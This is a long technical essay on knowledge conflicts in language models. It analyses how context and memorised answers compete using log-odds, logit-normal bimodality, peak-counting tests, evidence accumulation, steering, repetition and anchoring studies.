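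Pooling the rewordings also hides differences between them. A model that always answers Warsaw to half of the wordings and London to the other half gets the same counts as one that is evenly divided on every wording. The first case could realistically happen, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording alone can shift a model from nearly all context answers to nearly all memory answers. Comparing the counts for each wording would help, but 100 answers spread over 20 wordings leave only about five for each.

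Xiao and colleagues applied the method to nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 70 billion parameters. They used nearly 17,000 questions from two medical sets and two general ones. Without a passage, the models had consistent knowledge more often than conflicting knowledge. When a model had two leading answers, one of them was usually correct.

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result from an earlier and much smaller check. The researchers drew three answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to each of 600 questions, at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. About 90% of the additional answers were identical to the top answer or synonyms of it, and the researchers concluded that most questions have a single memory answer. However, about half the time, three draws would miss a second answer that has a probability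 of 0.2.

Adding a passage raised the proportion of consistent correct knowledge for all nine models, most of all on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But the passage also made the smallest Qwen model on one medical set, and the Gemma models on Natural Questions, give answers that looked like guesses more often. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the length of the passages.

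KScope's passages all supported the correct answer, so they created no conflict when the model already answered a question correctly. KScope supplies a method for studying conflict more than a measurement of it. It comes closest to measuring conflict in the consistent wrong group, where a correct passage contradicts the model's answer from memory. Condensing the passage while keeping its content and fluency helped models reach the right answer in every group except this one. Adding details about the passage's source worked better in this group, but those prompts also included an instruction to put the passage ahead of the model's own memory, which may explain the gain.

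Running the tests with "The capital of Poland is London" in the prompt would measure a conflict directly. Keeping the question's wording fixed would be best, because different wordings could produce two peaks on their own.

### Looking for two groups of questions

We need a plot of each question's context share to tell whether questions fall into a context-following group and a memory-following group. Few papers on knowledge conflicts publish anything close to this.

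Luo and colleagues sampled each of five recent models repeatedly on the same questions, which would be enough to estimate how often each model gives the memory answer to each question, but their charts pool the answers by model and by set of questions. For every model, replies that pointed out the conflict were much more likely to keep the memory answer than replies that didn't. This doesn't show whether the two kinds of reply came from different questions or from repeated samples of the same ones.

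Fouilhé and colleagues charted only the average difference between the two answers' probabilities for each model. In a separate analysis, they averaged the log-odds of the answers' first tokens over 500 prompts. An average shows the centre of the distribution but not its spread, which matters more here.

Du and colleagues come closest to showing how subjects differ. For one Pythia model, they calculated a memorization ratio for each subject, sorted the ratios into five bins between 0 and 1, and plotted them against susceptibility. Subjects with high ratios had low susceptibility scores, as expected if contexts hardly affected the answer. Subjects with low ratios had scores anywhere from low to high. But the ratio is still based on counting replies, so for a single subject it is as ambiguous as a context rate.

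### How one bell curve becomes two peaks

If someone plotted the shares for 2,000 questions and found one peak near 0 and another near 1, the peaks wouldn't prove that there are two kinds of question. Questions that vary smoothly around a single average can produce the same plot.

Converting log-odds to shares squeezes large log-odds together. All those above 2.2 become shares between 0.9 and 1. If the log-odds are widely spread, many questions end up with shares above 0.9 and many others with shares below 0.1.

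To find where the second peak appears, assume that the log-odds across questions follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The shares then have what statisticians call a logit-normal distribution. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, give its density at a share p as

f(p) = 1 / [σ √(2π) p(1 − p)] × exp(−[ln(p / (1 − p)) − μ]² / (2σ²))

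The exponential is the bell curve, which falls away from the centre. The factor 1 / [p(1 − p)] comes from squeezing log-odds into shares. It equals 4 at a share of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99, so it pushes the density up towards both ends. The plot has one peak or two, depending on which effect is stronger.

Setting the derivative of ln f(p) to zero gives the condition for a peak or a trough:

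ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + σ²(2p − 1)

If the bell curve is centred on 0, then μ = 0 and p = 0.5 is always a solution. Just above 0.5, the left side is close to 2(2p − 1), and it grows faster than that further out. When σ² is 2 or less, the right side stays smaller than the left, so 0.5 is the only solution and the shares have one peak there. When σ² is greater than 2, the right side is larger at first, but it can't exceed σ² and the left side grows without limit, so the two are equal again at some higher p. By symmetry, there is also a solution below 0.5. The shares then have peaks at these two solutions and a trough at 0.5.

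The second peak appears once the variance of the log-odds exceeds 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation above about 1.41. A share below 0.1 or above 0.9 corresponds to log-odds below -2.197 or above 2.197, which gives the proportions in the table.

| Standard deviation of log-odds | Shares below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Shares between 0.4 and 0.6 | Peaks in the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 31% | one, at 0.5 |
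| 1.41 | 12% | 23% | one, at 0.5 |
| 2 | 27% | 16% | two, near 0.02 and 0.98 |
| 4 | 58% | 8% | two, almost at 0 and 1 |

With a standard deviation of 4 in log-odds, a histogram of probability shares would have one cluster near 0, another near 1, and few questions in between. The log-odds of the same questions have a single peak at zero, which is an even split between context and memory.

The bell curve can also have a mean other than 0. If its mean and standard deviation are both 4, about 67% of shares lie above 0.9 and 6% below 0.1. The low shares may just be the lower tail of one distribution, though a reader might describe the model as usually following the context except on a minority of firmly memorized facts.

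The split in shares is still real. A user who asks the model two of these questions may well get London nearly every time on one and the memory answer nearly every time on the other. But this doesn't show that a boundary separates the two questions or that they differ in kind. The log-odds are better evidence for that, because the conversion to shares would produce the same two peaks whatever had caused the spread.

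### Temperature and sharper models

Changing the temperature rescales the log-odds and their standard deviation, so the rows of the table can describe one model at different temperatures. If its log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 at temperature 1, the standard deviation is 2 at temperature 0.5 and 4 at temperature 0.25. The proportion of questions with a share below 0.1 or above 0.9 rises from 3% to 27% to 58%, and the second peak appears when the temperature drops below about 0.71. At temperature 0, every share is 0 or 1 except for exact ties, so tests of commercial models at that setting will always find two groups of questions unless the context answer or the memory answer wins every time.

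Lowering the temperature makes two peaks emerge across questions, but it weakens the second peak in the answers to a single question. If London has a probability of 0.60 and Warsaw 0.40 at temperature 1, they have about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.25.

If post-training doubled every log-odds value, it would change the shares exactly as halving the temperature would. A single-peaked set of shares could then become two-peaked even though the model still favoured the same answers.

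In the results from Fouilhé and colleagues, post-training must have changed which answer was ahead on many questions, because the memory rates moved by tens of points in both directions. Doubling the log-odds would have left those rates unchanged, since it can't move any question across 0. The rates can't show whether post-training also made the models more confident.

A model's average probability for the context answer can rise because the model favours the context on more questions or because it is more confident on the same ones. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) charts the average probabilities of the original and substituted answers for Llama-2-7b and its chat version. Suppose a base model's log-odds in favour of the context answer have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Holmes and colleagues calculate that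 the context answer's average share is then 0.70. Doubling every log-odds value raises the average to about 0.78, though the context answer still leads on the same 84% of questions. A higher average share in a chat model could therefore reflect either change, and publishing the log-odds for each question would distinguish them.

### What psychologists learned from counting peaks

Psychologists have long treated two peaks in a distribution as a sign of two mental processes. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, illustrate the reasoning with experiments in which people classified faces as male or female by moving a mouse to one of two corners of the screen. When a man's face had slightly feminine features, the average path bent towards the wrong corner.

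Two accounts fit that average. If both categories compete throughout in a single process, most paths should bend somewhat, to varying degrees, and the distribution of bending should have one peak. If people instead make a quick first judgment that a slower second one sometimes corrects, the distribution should have two peaks, because some paths should go straight to the right corner while others start towards the wrong one and then swerve. Freeman and Dale note, though, that two such "processes" may just be two modes of one system.

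Freeman and Dale compared three ways of detecting a second peak. The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's shape. The dip test measures how far the data depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. The third method fits one bell curve and then two, and uses a score called Akaike's information criterion to test whether the second curve improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. They ran all three on simulated data from 1,760 combinations of settings, varying the distance between two groups, their relative sizes, the skew and the number of observations.

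| Method | Reported two peaks when there was one group | Reported two peaks when there were two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bimodality coefficient | 21% | 65% |
| Dip test | 0% | 58% |
| Comparing one and two bell curves | 81% | 94% |

(These are the figures in the paper's text. Its own table gives slightly different ones, including 14% for the coefficient's false alarms.)

Freeman and Dale recommend the dip test. Its detection rate is low partly because they counted any sample with two groups as bimodal, even when the groups were so close that they would merge into a single peak. With 2,000 observations and no skew, the test detected two groups of equal size only when they were at least about 3 standard deviations apart. When one group held only 5% of the observations, they had to be about 7 standard deviations apart.

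If the log-odds had a standard deviation of 2 within both the memory-following and the context-following questions, two equally large groups would need averages about 6 apart for the dip test to reliably separate them. The gap would have to be much larger if only a small group of questions followed memory. So a single peak in the log-odds would not rule out two groups.

The result can also depend on the method when the data are real. *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and ‘Free Choice’ Saccades* analysed reaction times for eye movements. The coefficient suggested two peaks in 45 of 180 cases, while the comparison of fitted curves suggested two peaks in 117.

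The coefficient has a particular weakness that would affect context shares. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, a paper that Freeman and Dale co-wrote, give the formula as

BC = (m₃² + 1) / [m₄ + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))]

Here m₃ is the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), m₄ is the excess kurtosis (roughly, how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve's) and n is the number of observations. A flat distribution scores 5/9 (about 0.556), and researchers take higher values as a sign of two peaks. Because skewness raises the score, a lopsided distribution with one peak can pass the threshold. Pfister and colleagues give an example that scores higher than a nearly identical distribution with two clear peaks. They add that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, so it can't support a proper significance test. They suggest using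 it alongside the dip test and inspecting the data by eye when the two disagree.

The distribution of context shares is often lopsided, because many models follow the context on most questions. If the log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the shares have a single peak near the top of the scale and a long tail below it. For a large sample, the bimodality coefficient is about 0.59, which wrongly suggests two peaks.

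Limits on a scale can have a similar effect in psychology. *The Affective Ising Model*, an analysis of how people's feelings change over time, found coefficients above the threshold in 65% of its data sets. A standard model of a single fluctuating process gave values of only about 0.4, but larger ones when it was confined within limits.

Even with a better test, the result depends on the scale. For a single bell curve of log-odds centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, the coefficient is about 0.33 on the log-odds and 0.77 on the shares. The dip test would also correctly find two peaks in a large enough sample of those shares. To find out whether the questions form two groups, researchers should apply the test to the log-odds. They should also allow for repeated subjects, because prompts about the same country are not independent observations, and the 2,000 capital prompts that Fouilhé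 and colleagues used cover at most 218 countries.

*Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions* evaluates a test for mixtures of two groups that doesn't involve counting peaks. The test applies when an experiment has several conditions that change only the proportions of the two groups. Wherever the two groups' curves are equally high, the combined curve has that same height in every condition, so all the combined curves should cross at one point. Converting log-odds to shares multiplies the height of every curve at a given point by the same factor, so the curves still share a crossing after the conversion.

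The five question wordings that Fouilhé and colleagues tried on the same capital prompts would suit this test. If changing the wording only moved questions between a memory group and a context group, all five curves would cross at the same point. If it shifted a single bell curve without changing its width, each pair of curves would cross halfway between their centres, generally at a different point for each pair. The test needs at least three wordings, because any two different curves cross somewhere.

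## Flips as contextual evidence is added

A flip occurs when the log-odds cross 0, so that London becomes more probable than Warsaw or the reverse. As a prompt supplies more evidence for London, the log-odds might rise gradually through 0, or they might stay low and then jump.

Physicists draw the same distinction for changes of state. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives the example of water and vapour, where density jumps from one value to another as temperature or pressure varies. A steep curve can look like a jump when the variable changes in large steps, but small enough steps will show intermediate values, which a true jump does not have.

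Prompts change by whole words, so evidence can't be added in ever-smaller steps. In practice, we can check whether one added piece of evidence moves the log-odds far more than similar pieces before and after it.

### Evidence that accumulates

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of how a model's answers change as its prompt grows. The researchers asked models whether they would say certain statements and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Before each question, the prompt contained 0 to 128 earlier exchanges whose answers all fitted one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. With enough examples, the model answered as the persona would.

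Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In logarithms, the rule is a sum:

log-odds after the examples = log-odds before the examples + weight of the examples

The first term, b, is negative if the model is initially unlikely to answer as the persona would. If every example counted equally, the second term would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. But earlier studies had found that the benefit of each further example shrinks, roughly as A/nᵅ for the nth one, where A and α are constants. Adding up these contributions gives approximately A/(1 − α) × N¹⁻ᵅ. Writing γ for A/(1 − α), the formula becomes

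log-odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

The log-odds rise smoothly. Converting them to a share of probability produces an S-shaped curve, because the share changes slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest in the middle.

To see how this would look in a knowledge conflict, suppose that the log-odds of London over Warsaw are −4 + 2√N after N pieces of evidence for London. (Here b is −4, γ is 2 and α is 0.5.)

| Pieces of evidence | Log-odds | Context share | Answer under greedy decoding |
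|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | Warsaw |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | Warsaw |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 9 | 2 | 0.88 | London |
| 16 | 4 | 0.98 | London |

The model answers Warsaw with three pieces of evidence and London with five, but its probabilities change gradually. London's share rises from 0.37 to 0.62 between those points, and no single piece of evidence anywhere on the curve adds more than 14 percentage points.

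Each piece of evidence adds less than the one before, so a model that assigns higher initial probability to its own answer needs disproportionately more evidence to flip. If the log-odds started at −8 instead of −4, the model would flip at 16 pieces instead of 4.

### Adding steering to the examples

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the models' answers from the inside. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They obtained the pattern by subtracting the average activity for one kind of answer from the average activity for the opposite kind, and they added it at a single layer with an adjustable strength, m. According to their account, steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds regardless of the prompt:

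log-odds = a·m + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

The constant a converts the steering strength into log-odds. Setting the left side to 0 gives the number of examples at which the answer flips:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

In the London example, steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the crossing from 4 pieces of evidence to 2.25, so the third piece would flip the answer. The same steering raises the share by 3 points with no evidence, 23 points with four pieces and 1 point with 16. A small amount of steering can therefore change the share a lot near the crossing and very little far from it, even though it always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

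To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 different numbers of examples with 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly set aside two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the four constants to the rest and predicted the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. Predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was 0.97 or 0.98 for two other models of similar size and for Llama-3.1-70B.

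These predictions were for new steering strengths on personas the formula had already been fitted to, so they don't test whether constants fitted to one persona work for another. The additive rule also broke down under strong steering, when the probabilities drifted towards 0.5 even after many examples.

None of these experiments tested a stored fact. Post-training discourages the five main personas, so their low starting odds might have reflected that training in particular. But the formula also worked, though less well (a correlation of 0.87), for harmless traits that the models were more likely to adopt, such as an interest in science. Another test used sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. This test is the closest to a knowledge conflict,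 because the examples contradict what the model learned in training about the meanings of the labels.

Even there, each example was a new sentence that gave further evidence of the swap. A second copy of "The capital of Poland is London" adds no new information, so the formula may not apply to it.

### Repeating the same claim

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed a question with up to 1,000 copies of a sentence asserting a particular answer. They tracked the logit gap between that answer and the model's original one. In some cases the model switched to the asserted answer almost at once, and in some only after many copies. In others it never switched, because the gap levelled off before reaching 0.

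Adding copies of the evidence has less and less effect because of how attention works. An attention head, which carries information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones, outputs a weighted average of that information. Once the copies make up most of the average, another copy hardly changes it. Hu and colleagues prove that the logits approach a limit that depends on the question and the model, assuming unlimited prompt length and a common method of encoding word positions.

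A simple formula, chosen only for illustration, can reproduce all three outcomes. It sets the log-odds to −4 + c × N/(N + 1), where N is the number of copies and c is the most that repetition can add. If c is 10, the first copy flips the answer. If c is 4.2, the two answers tie at 20 copies and the 21st flips the answer. If c is 3, the log-odds stay below −1, so the context share stays below 0.27 however often the claim appears.

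Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the log-odds keep growing as long as γ is positive, so enough examples will always flip the answer. Telling the two accounts apart may take a long series of prompts.

Hu and colleagues used their estimate of the limit to predict which answers would flip. Where the repeated claim contradicted a correct answer, the predictions at 1,000 copies were right 80% of the time on average across six models. For Falcon3-7B, the accuracy was 84.7%, but the paper's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, implies that one of the two outcomes made up at least about 83% of the cases, so always predicting that outcome would have been about as accurate. The probabilities themselves are better evidence for a limit, because they stopped changing as the copies accumulated.

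A limit for each question is compatible with the earlier finding that Fouilhé and colleagues' Pythia models reached context rates of 85% to 97% when the false claim appeared twice. Those rates could arise if most questions flip early and a few never flip.

### Repetition against independent evidence

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether separate documents influence a model more than paraphrases of a single document. Its dataset contains 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade gave models up to ten documents that opposed their original answer, either all distinct or all paraphrases of one document.

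Naphade defines the flip threshold as the smallest number of documents needed to reverse a model's answer, averaged over the questions where the answer reverses.

| Model | Flips, general setting | Flips, distinct documents | Threshold, distinct | Flips, paraphrases | Threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
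| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

The general setting covers nearly all the questions and apparently uses documents from both sides, which would explain why flips were much rarer there.

In all four models, paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did. With 200 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the gaps for Llama and Qwen3 would be weak evidence on their own.

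Paraphrases also had higher thresholds, despite their higher flip rates. Both can be true because the average threshold excludes questions that never flip. If paraphrases eventually flip some answers that distinct documents leave unchanged, those late flips raise both the flip rate and the average threshold.

For Llama, distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as more were added. A single document involves no repetition, so any difference there must come from something else, such as the rewriting or the choice of document.

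The steps were also too large to show whether the log-odds rose gradually or abruptly, because each one added a whole document of up to about 400 words. Llama's threshold on distinct documents averaged 1.27, and since no threshold can be below 1, at least 73% of these flips came with the first document.

These models' initial answers were also fairly uncertain. Their average entropy before they were given any context was between 0.76 and 0.85 bits, which for a single question would mean a probability of about 0.72 to 0.78 for the favoured answer. One of Naphade's prompts has models write down their probabilities, so these figures may be the models' own estimates. Firmly memorised facts would probably take more evidence to flip.

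Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured each answer's share of the probability directly in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, by comparing the probabilities of two complete answers. Four copies of one source raised the share of the answer they supported by between 9 and 52 points, depending on the model and the questions. Dividing 160 words from one source into four records, without changing the words or their order, raised that share by 10 to 33 points.

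Part of that effect came from the headers and labels on the extra records. When Liu and colleagues made the formatting and length identical, the gains from spreading the words over four records fell to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, but stayed positive in all 16 comparisons. The order of the records also mattered. In a separate test on invented products, splitting four independent reports into separate records, instead of presenting them as one record, raised Qwen3-8B's share by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

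Other results on repetition are mixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating information could reverse a model's preference for the more credible of two sources. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ross and others in which duplicates and paraphrases hardly helped models answer questions about fictional subjects, while diverse documents helped a lot. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that most models are somewhat sensitive to whether messages share a source. It also found that models adopted another system's mistake more often if that wrong answer was already plausible to them.

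The number of documents is a poor measure of how much evidence a prompt contains. When the probability of the context's answer is plotted against that number, the curve may bend or jump because of the documents' formatting, order or overlap.

### How strongly a claim must be worded

No study has found a level of certainty at which a claim starts to flip answers. The closest evidence is a ranking by Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They expressed each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways and tested whether models accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. The analysis covered 16 models and, for each, only the facts it had answered correctly without the claim.

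Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" ranked significantly above average, as did formal statements, emotional appeals and sentences phrased as if to a child. Statements that the capital "might be" London, reports that somebody's brother believes it, and claims phrased as questions ranked below average. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) similarly found that presenting a false claim as an unverified quotation reduced a Llama model's false answers.

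Models thus respond to some signs of doubt, but a ranking doesn't show how much each wording changes the log-odds. The questions also called for a yes or no, and the 2024 study by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that adding "Definitely" mattered mainly for such questions. Some wordings differ in more than strength. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked high, but a model that goes along with it may simply be treating the claim as hypothetical.

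A false claim can prevail even when the prompt contains good evidence against it. In another test in *Knowledge After Collapse*, models that had first answered correctly received a false correction along with a verified passage supporting the correct answer. Only 22 of 115 replies were correct under strict marking.

Longer arguments don't reliably have more effect either. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed each model an argument for a wrong option after it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Averaged over seven models, 48.4% of answers changed with one sentence of argument and 50.2% with ten. Across the same lengths, the rate rose from 61.4% to 71.9% for Qwen3.5-4B but fell from 19.1% to 15.7% for the larger Qwen3.5-35B, although the fall was within the margin of error.

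### Why averages hide sharp flips

Averaging over questions can hide even more than averaging over models, including whether each question flips gradually or in a single step. Suppose that 100 questions all follow the S-shaped curve in the London example. In a second set of 100, each question's share jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 in a single step, but the amount of evidence needed varies. Ten questions have flipped by the first piece of evidence, 50 by the fourth, 90 by the ninth and all 100 by the sixteenth.

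| Pieces of evidence | Mean share, gradual questions | Mean share, jumping questions | Context rate, gradual | Context rate, jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined (ties) | 50% |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 100% | 90% |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |

The mean shares match to two decimal places. The context rates under greedy decoding differ, but they are misleading because the gradual questions appear to flip suddenly and the jumping questions appear to change gradually.

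The same problem arises in research on how models learn. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) notes that step-like learning of single items can add up to any steadily improving curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), which charts how AI agents improve with time on a task, found that several S-shaped curves fitted its data almost equally well. One describes gradual growth and another arises from tasks with a spread of difficulties, so a good fit wasn't enough to choose between them.

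Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to probabilities averaged over 100 prompts for each combination of steering and number of examples. Each prompt had its own random examples and question. They report that the formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore strong evidence about how the average behaves, but the probabilities for a single question could still change more abruptly. This is a real concern for knowledge conflicts because, in Hu and colleagues' results, the number of copies needed for a flip varied so much between questions.

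### Telling a steep curve from a jump

A sudden flip does not by itself show that the model switched from recalling Warsaw to copying London. In the London example, greedy decoding changes from Warsaw to London within two pieces of evidence, even though the formula is only a sum that passes through 0, with no switch between processes.

A sudden rise in the share is only slightly better evidence of a switch, because converting log-odds to a share makes the middle of the curve steep. A jump in the log-odds would rule out a smooth sum like the one in the example, but it wouldn't establish a switch, because a single process could respond strongly to one decisive sentence. A gradual rise wouldn't rule out a switch either, because one process could gradually take over from another.

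To distinguish a steep curve from a jump, researchers would need to measure the log-odds for each question at closely spaced amounts of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes close to this design. It presents 256 cases in each scientific field with every amount of evidence from 0 to 16 pieces, and measures how far the model's log-odds have moved from their starting point after each piece. The cases concern scientific hypotheses, but the method would also work for questions about capitals.

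A version for knowledge conflicts could begin with 16 neutral sentences before the question and replace them one at a time with different reports that London is the capital. This would keep the prompt length roughly constant, which matters because unrelated text alone can change the context rate. Before averaging the curves for different questions, researchers could align them where each crosses 0, so that differences in threshold wouldn't blur the slope.

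Repeating the series with the reports in a different order would help explain any leap. If the leap followed the same report wherever it appeared, that report would be unusually persuasive. If the leap always came after, for example, the sixth report, regardless of which report was sixth, the amount of evidence would matter more than its content.

Steering allows a stricter test of whether a flip is a true jump, because its strength can change by any amount. Once the steps in strength are small enough, halving them roughly halves the largest change in log-odds between neighbouring settings if the curve is smooth, but leaves that change about the same if there is a true jump.

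## Intermediate probabilities and in-between answers

If the log-odds rise gradually as evidence accumulates, the context answer and the memory answer must be about equally probable for some prompts. This is one of several results that can look like a compromise between the two sources. They are easiest to tell apart when the answer is a number, for example when a model's memory answer is 1975 and a document gives 1987.

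| What happens | Probabilities on one prompt | Repeated samples of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate split | about 0.5 on each year | 1975 about half the time, 1987 the other half |
| Average over decided prompts | nearly 1 on one year, which varies between prompts | the same year almost every time |
| In-between answer | most on a year such as 1981 | mostly 1981 |
| Reply that reports both | most on words that open an explanation | both years, each with its source |

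The context share, or its mean, can be 0.50 in every row. For example, if 1981 has a probability of 0.90 and the other two years have 0.05 each, the share is 0.50, although the model will nearly always answer 1981. The combined probability of the other two years, which is only 0.10 here, reveals this. A low combined probability can also mean that the model is about to report both answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) describes a system designed to do so.

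### What an even split could mean

Suppose that a single prompt about Poland really does give London and Warsaw about half the probability each. One explanation is that the model is unsure of the fact. Pham and Tran set out how an ideal decision-maker would weigh the sources when they disagree:

ln [P(context is right) / P(memory is right)] = ln(ρ_c / ρ_m) + evidence

Here ρ_c and ρ_m are how often the context and the memory are right in conflicts of this kind, and the second term is the evidence about the particular case. Suppose documents are right in 60% of conflicts and memory in 30%, so the odds start at two to one for the document. If the model gives the same answer every time it is asked without the document, and such consistency is twice as common when memory is right as when the document is, the odds become one to one. An even split would then be sensible. But the formula describes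 what a model should do, and an even split doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence this way.

The model may instead be unsure whether the question is about the text or the real world. It could represent both that the text names London as the capital and that the real capital is Warsaw. It might still split its probability between them because the prompt doesn't make clear whether the user wants the answer for a reading exercise, which is London, or for a geography quiz, which is Warsaw.

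A third explanation doesn't involve either kind of doubt. Language models learn by predicting text, so if passages like this one continued with the stated answer about half the time in the training data, a good predictor would give that answer a probability of about one half.

A cruder version of this explanation relies on the frequency of single words. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that models rely on overall word frequency at the start of a passage, and less so as coherent context accumulates. If a prompt does little to settle the answer, London may gain probability simply because it is a more common word than Warsaw. Swapping the cities would help test this. Suppose the log-odds of the context answer are 0.8 for "The capital of Poland is London" and −0.4 for "The capital of the United Kingdom is Warsaw". The average, 0.2, estimates how strongly the model favors the context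 answer, and half the difference, 0.6, estimates the advantage of the word London. The second number would also include any difference in how well the model knows the two capitals, so the test needs many pairs of countries.

If the model answers confidently when asked without the false statement, it had little doubt beforehand, though the statement may have created some. Asking for the capital "according to the text above" and then "in reality" is more informative. If the model was only unsure which source the question was about, the context answer's share should move close to 1 with the first wording and close to 0 with the second. If the model had come to doubt the fact, the share should stay near 0.5 with the second wording.

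The explanation from training text is harder to isolate, because models also learn from text how to respond to phrases like "in reality". It fits fairly well with one earlier result, in which "Of course" raised one model's memory rate from 0% to 95% without adding any information about capitals. A stricter test would be to train small models on invented facts and control how often a false statement precedes each answer. If the share on new prompts followed those proportions, with the facts and questions held constant, the training text would be the likely cause.

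How far a document moves the model's probabilities doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Pham and Tran measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the context, using questions for which they could replace a correct context with a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was somewhat higher when the context was wrong. But among the wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly without context and 0.367 on the others, a difference well within the margin of error. The divergence could therefore be used to detect some conflicts, but not to tell whether the model knew the answer.

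### Choosing a number or averaging two

A model that chooses between its sources should answer 1975 or 1987, while one that averages them should give a year in between. The average of many replies can't distinguish these cases, because equal numbers of 1975s and 1987s average to 1981 even if no reply contains that year.

In-between answers do occur. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o had these two years to choose from and answered 1977. But models often write a year in pieces, such as "197" followed by "5", and joining the first three digits of the memory answer to the last digit of the document's answer gives 1977. The model may have spliced the two years together without weighing them as quantities, or the passage may have mentioned 1977 for some other reason.

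A better test would use two years for which splicing and averaging give different results. For 1967 and 1971, splicing gives 1961 and 1977, both outside the range between the two, while averaging would give 1969 or close to it.

Wu and colleagues' counts put an upper limit on how common such compromises were. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly by itself, only 6.5% of its replies to altered documents matched neither source, so at most 6.5% were compromises. For the other models, this limit ranged from 10% for Claude Opus to 26% for Llama-3. Many of the replies that matched neither source were probably ordinary errors, and some questions asked for names, which have no midpoint.

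### Evidence from anchoring

For decades, psychologists have studied a related effect called anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Several recent experiments test language models for it.

The largest set of questions comes from Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In one part of the experiment, a model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given anchor. It then estimated the quantity. The researchers collected 100 answers per question after a high anchor and 100 after a low one (30 for one of the models), and calculated

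anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. If anchors of 500 and 2,500 produced median answers of 1,000 and 1,800, the index would be 0.4.

On average, the models' answers shifted part of the way. The average index across the 11 models ranged from 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.618 for the small Llama-3.2-1B. Huang and colleagues put the usual range for people at about 0.4 to 0.6.

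GPT-4o's average index was 0.340, but that doesn't mean its answers to a typical question fell between its own guess and the anchor. On 36.7% of the questions there was a clear effect, which Huang and colleagues defined as a statistically significant difference with an index above 0.4. If the index were about 0.93 on those questions and 0 on all the others, the average would be the same, and the model would have nearly adopted the anchor on some questions and ignored it on the rest. Moderate shifts on most questions would also produce that average. The index for each question would help distinguish the two patterns, because a median usually lands on one of two values when the replies contain only those two. This test is less decisive when the model's own guesses vary widely. The formula also ignores the direction of a shift, so random variation raises the average.

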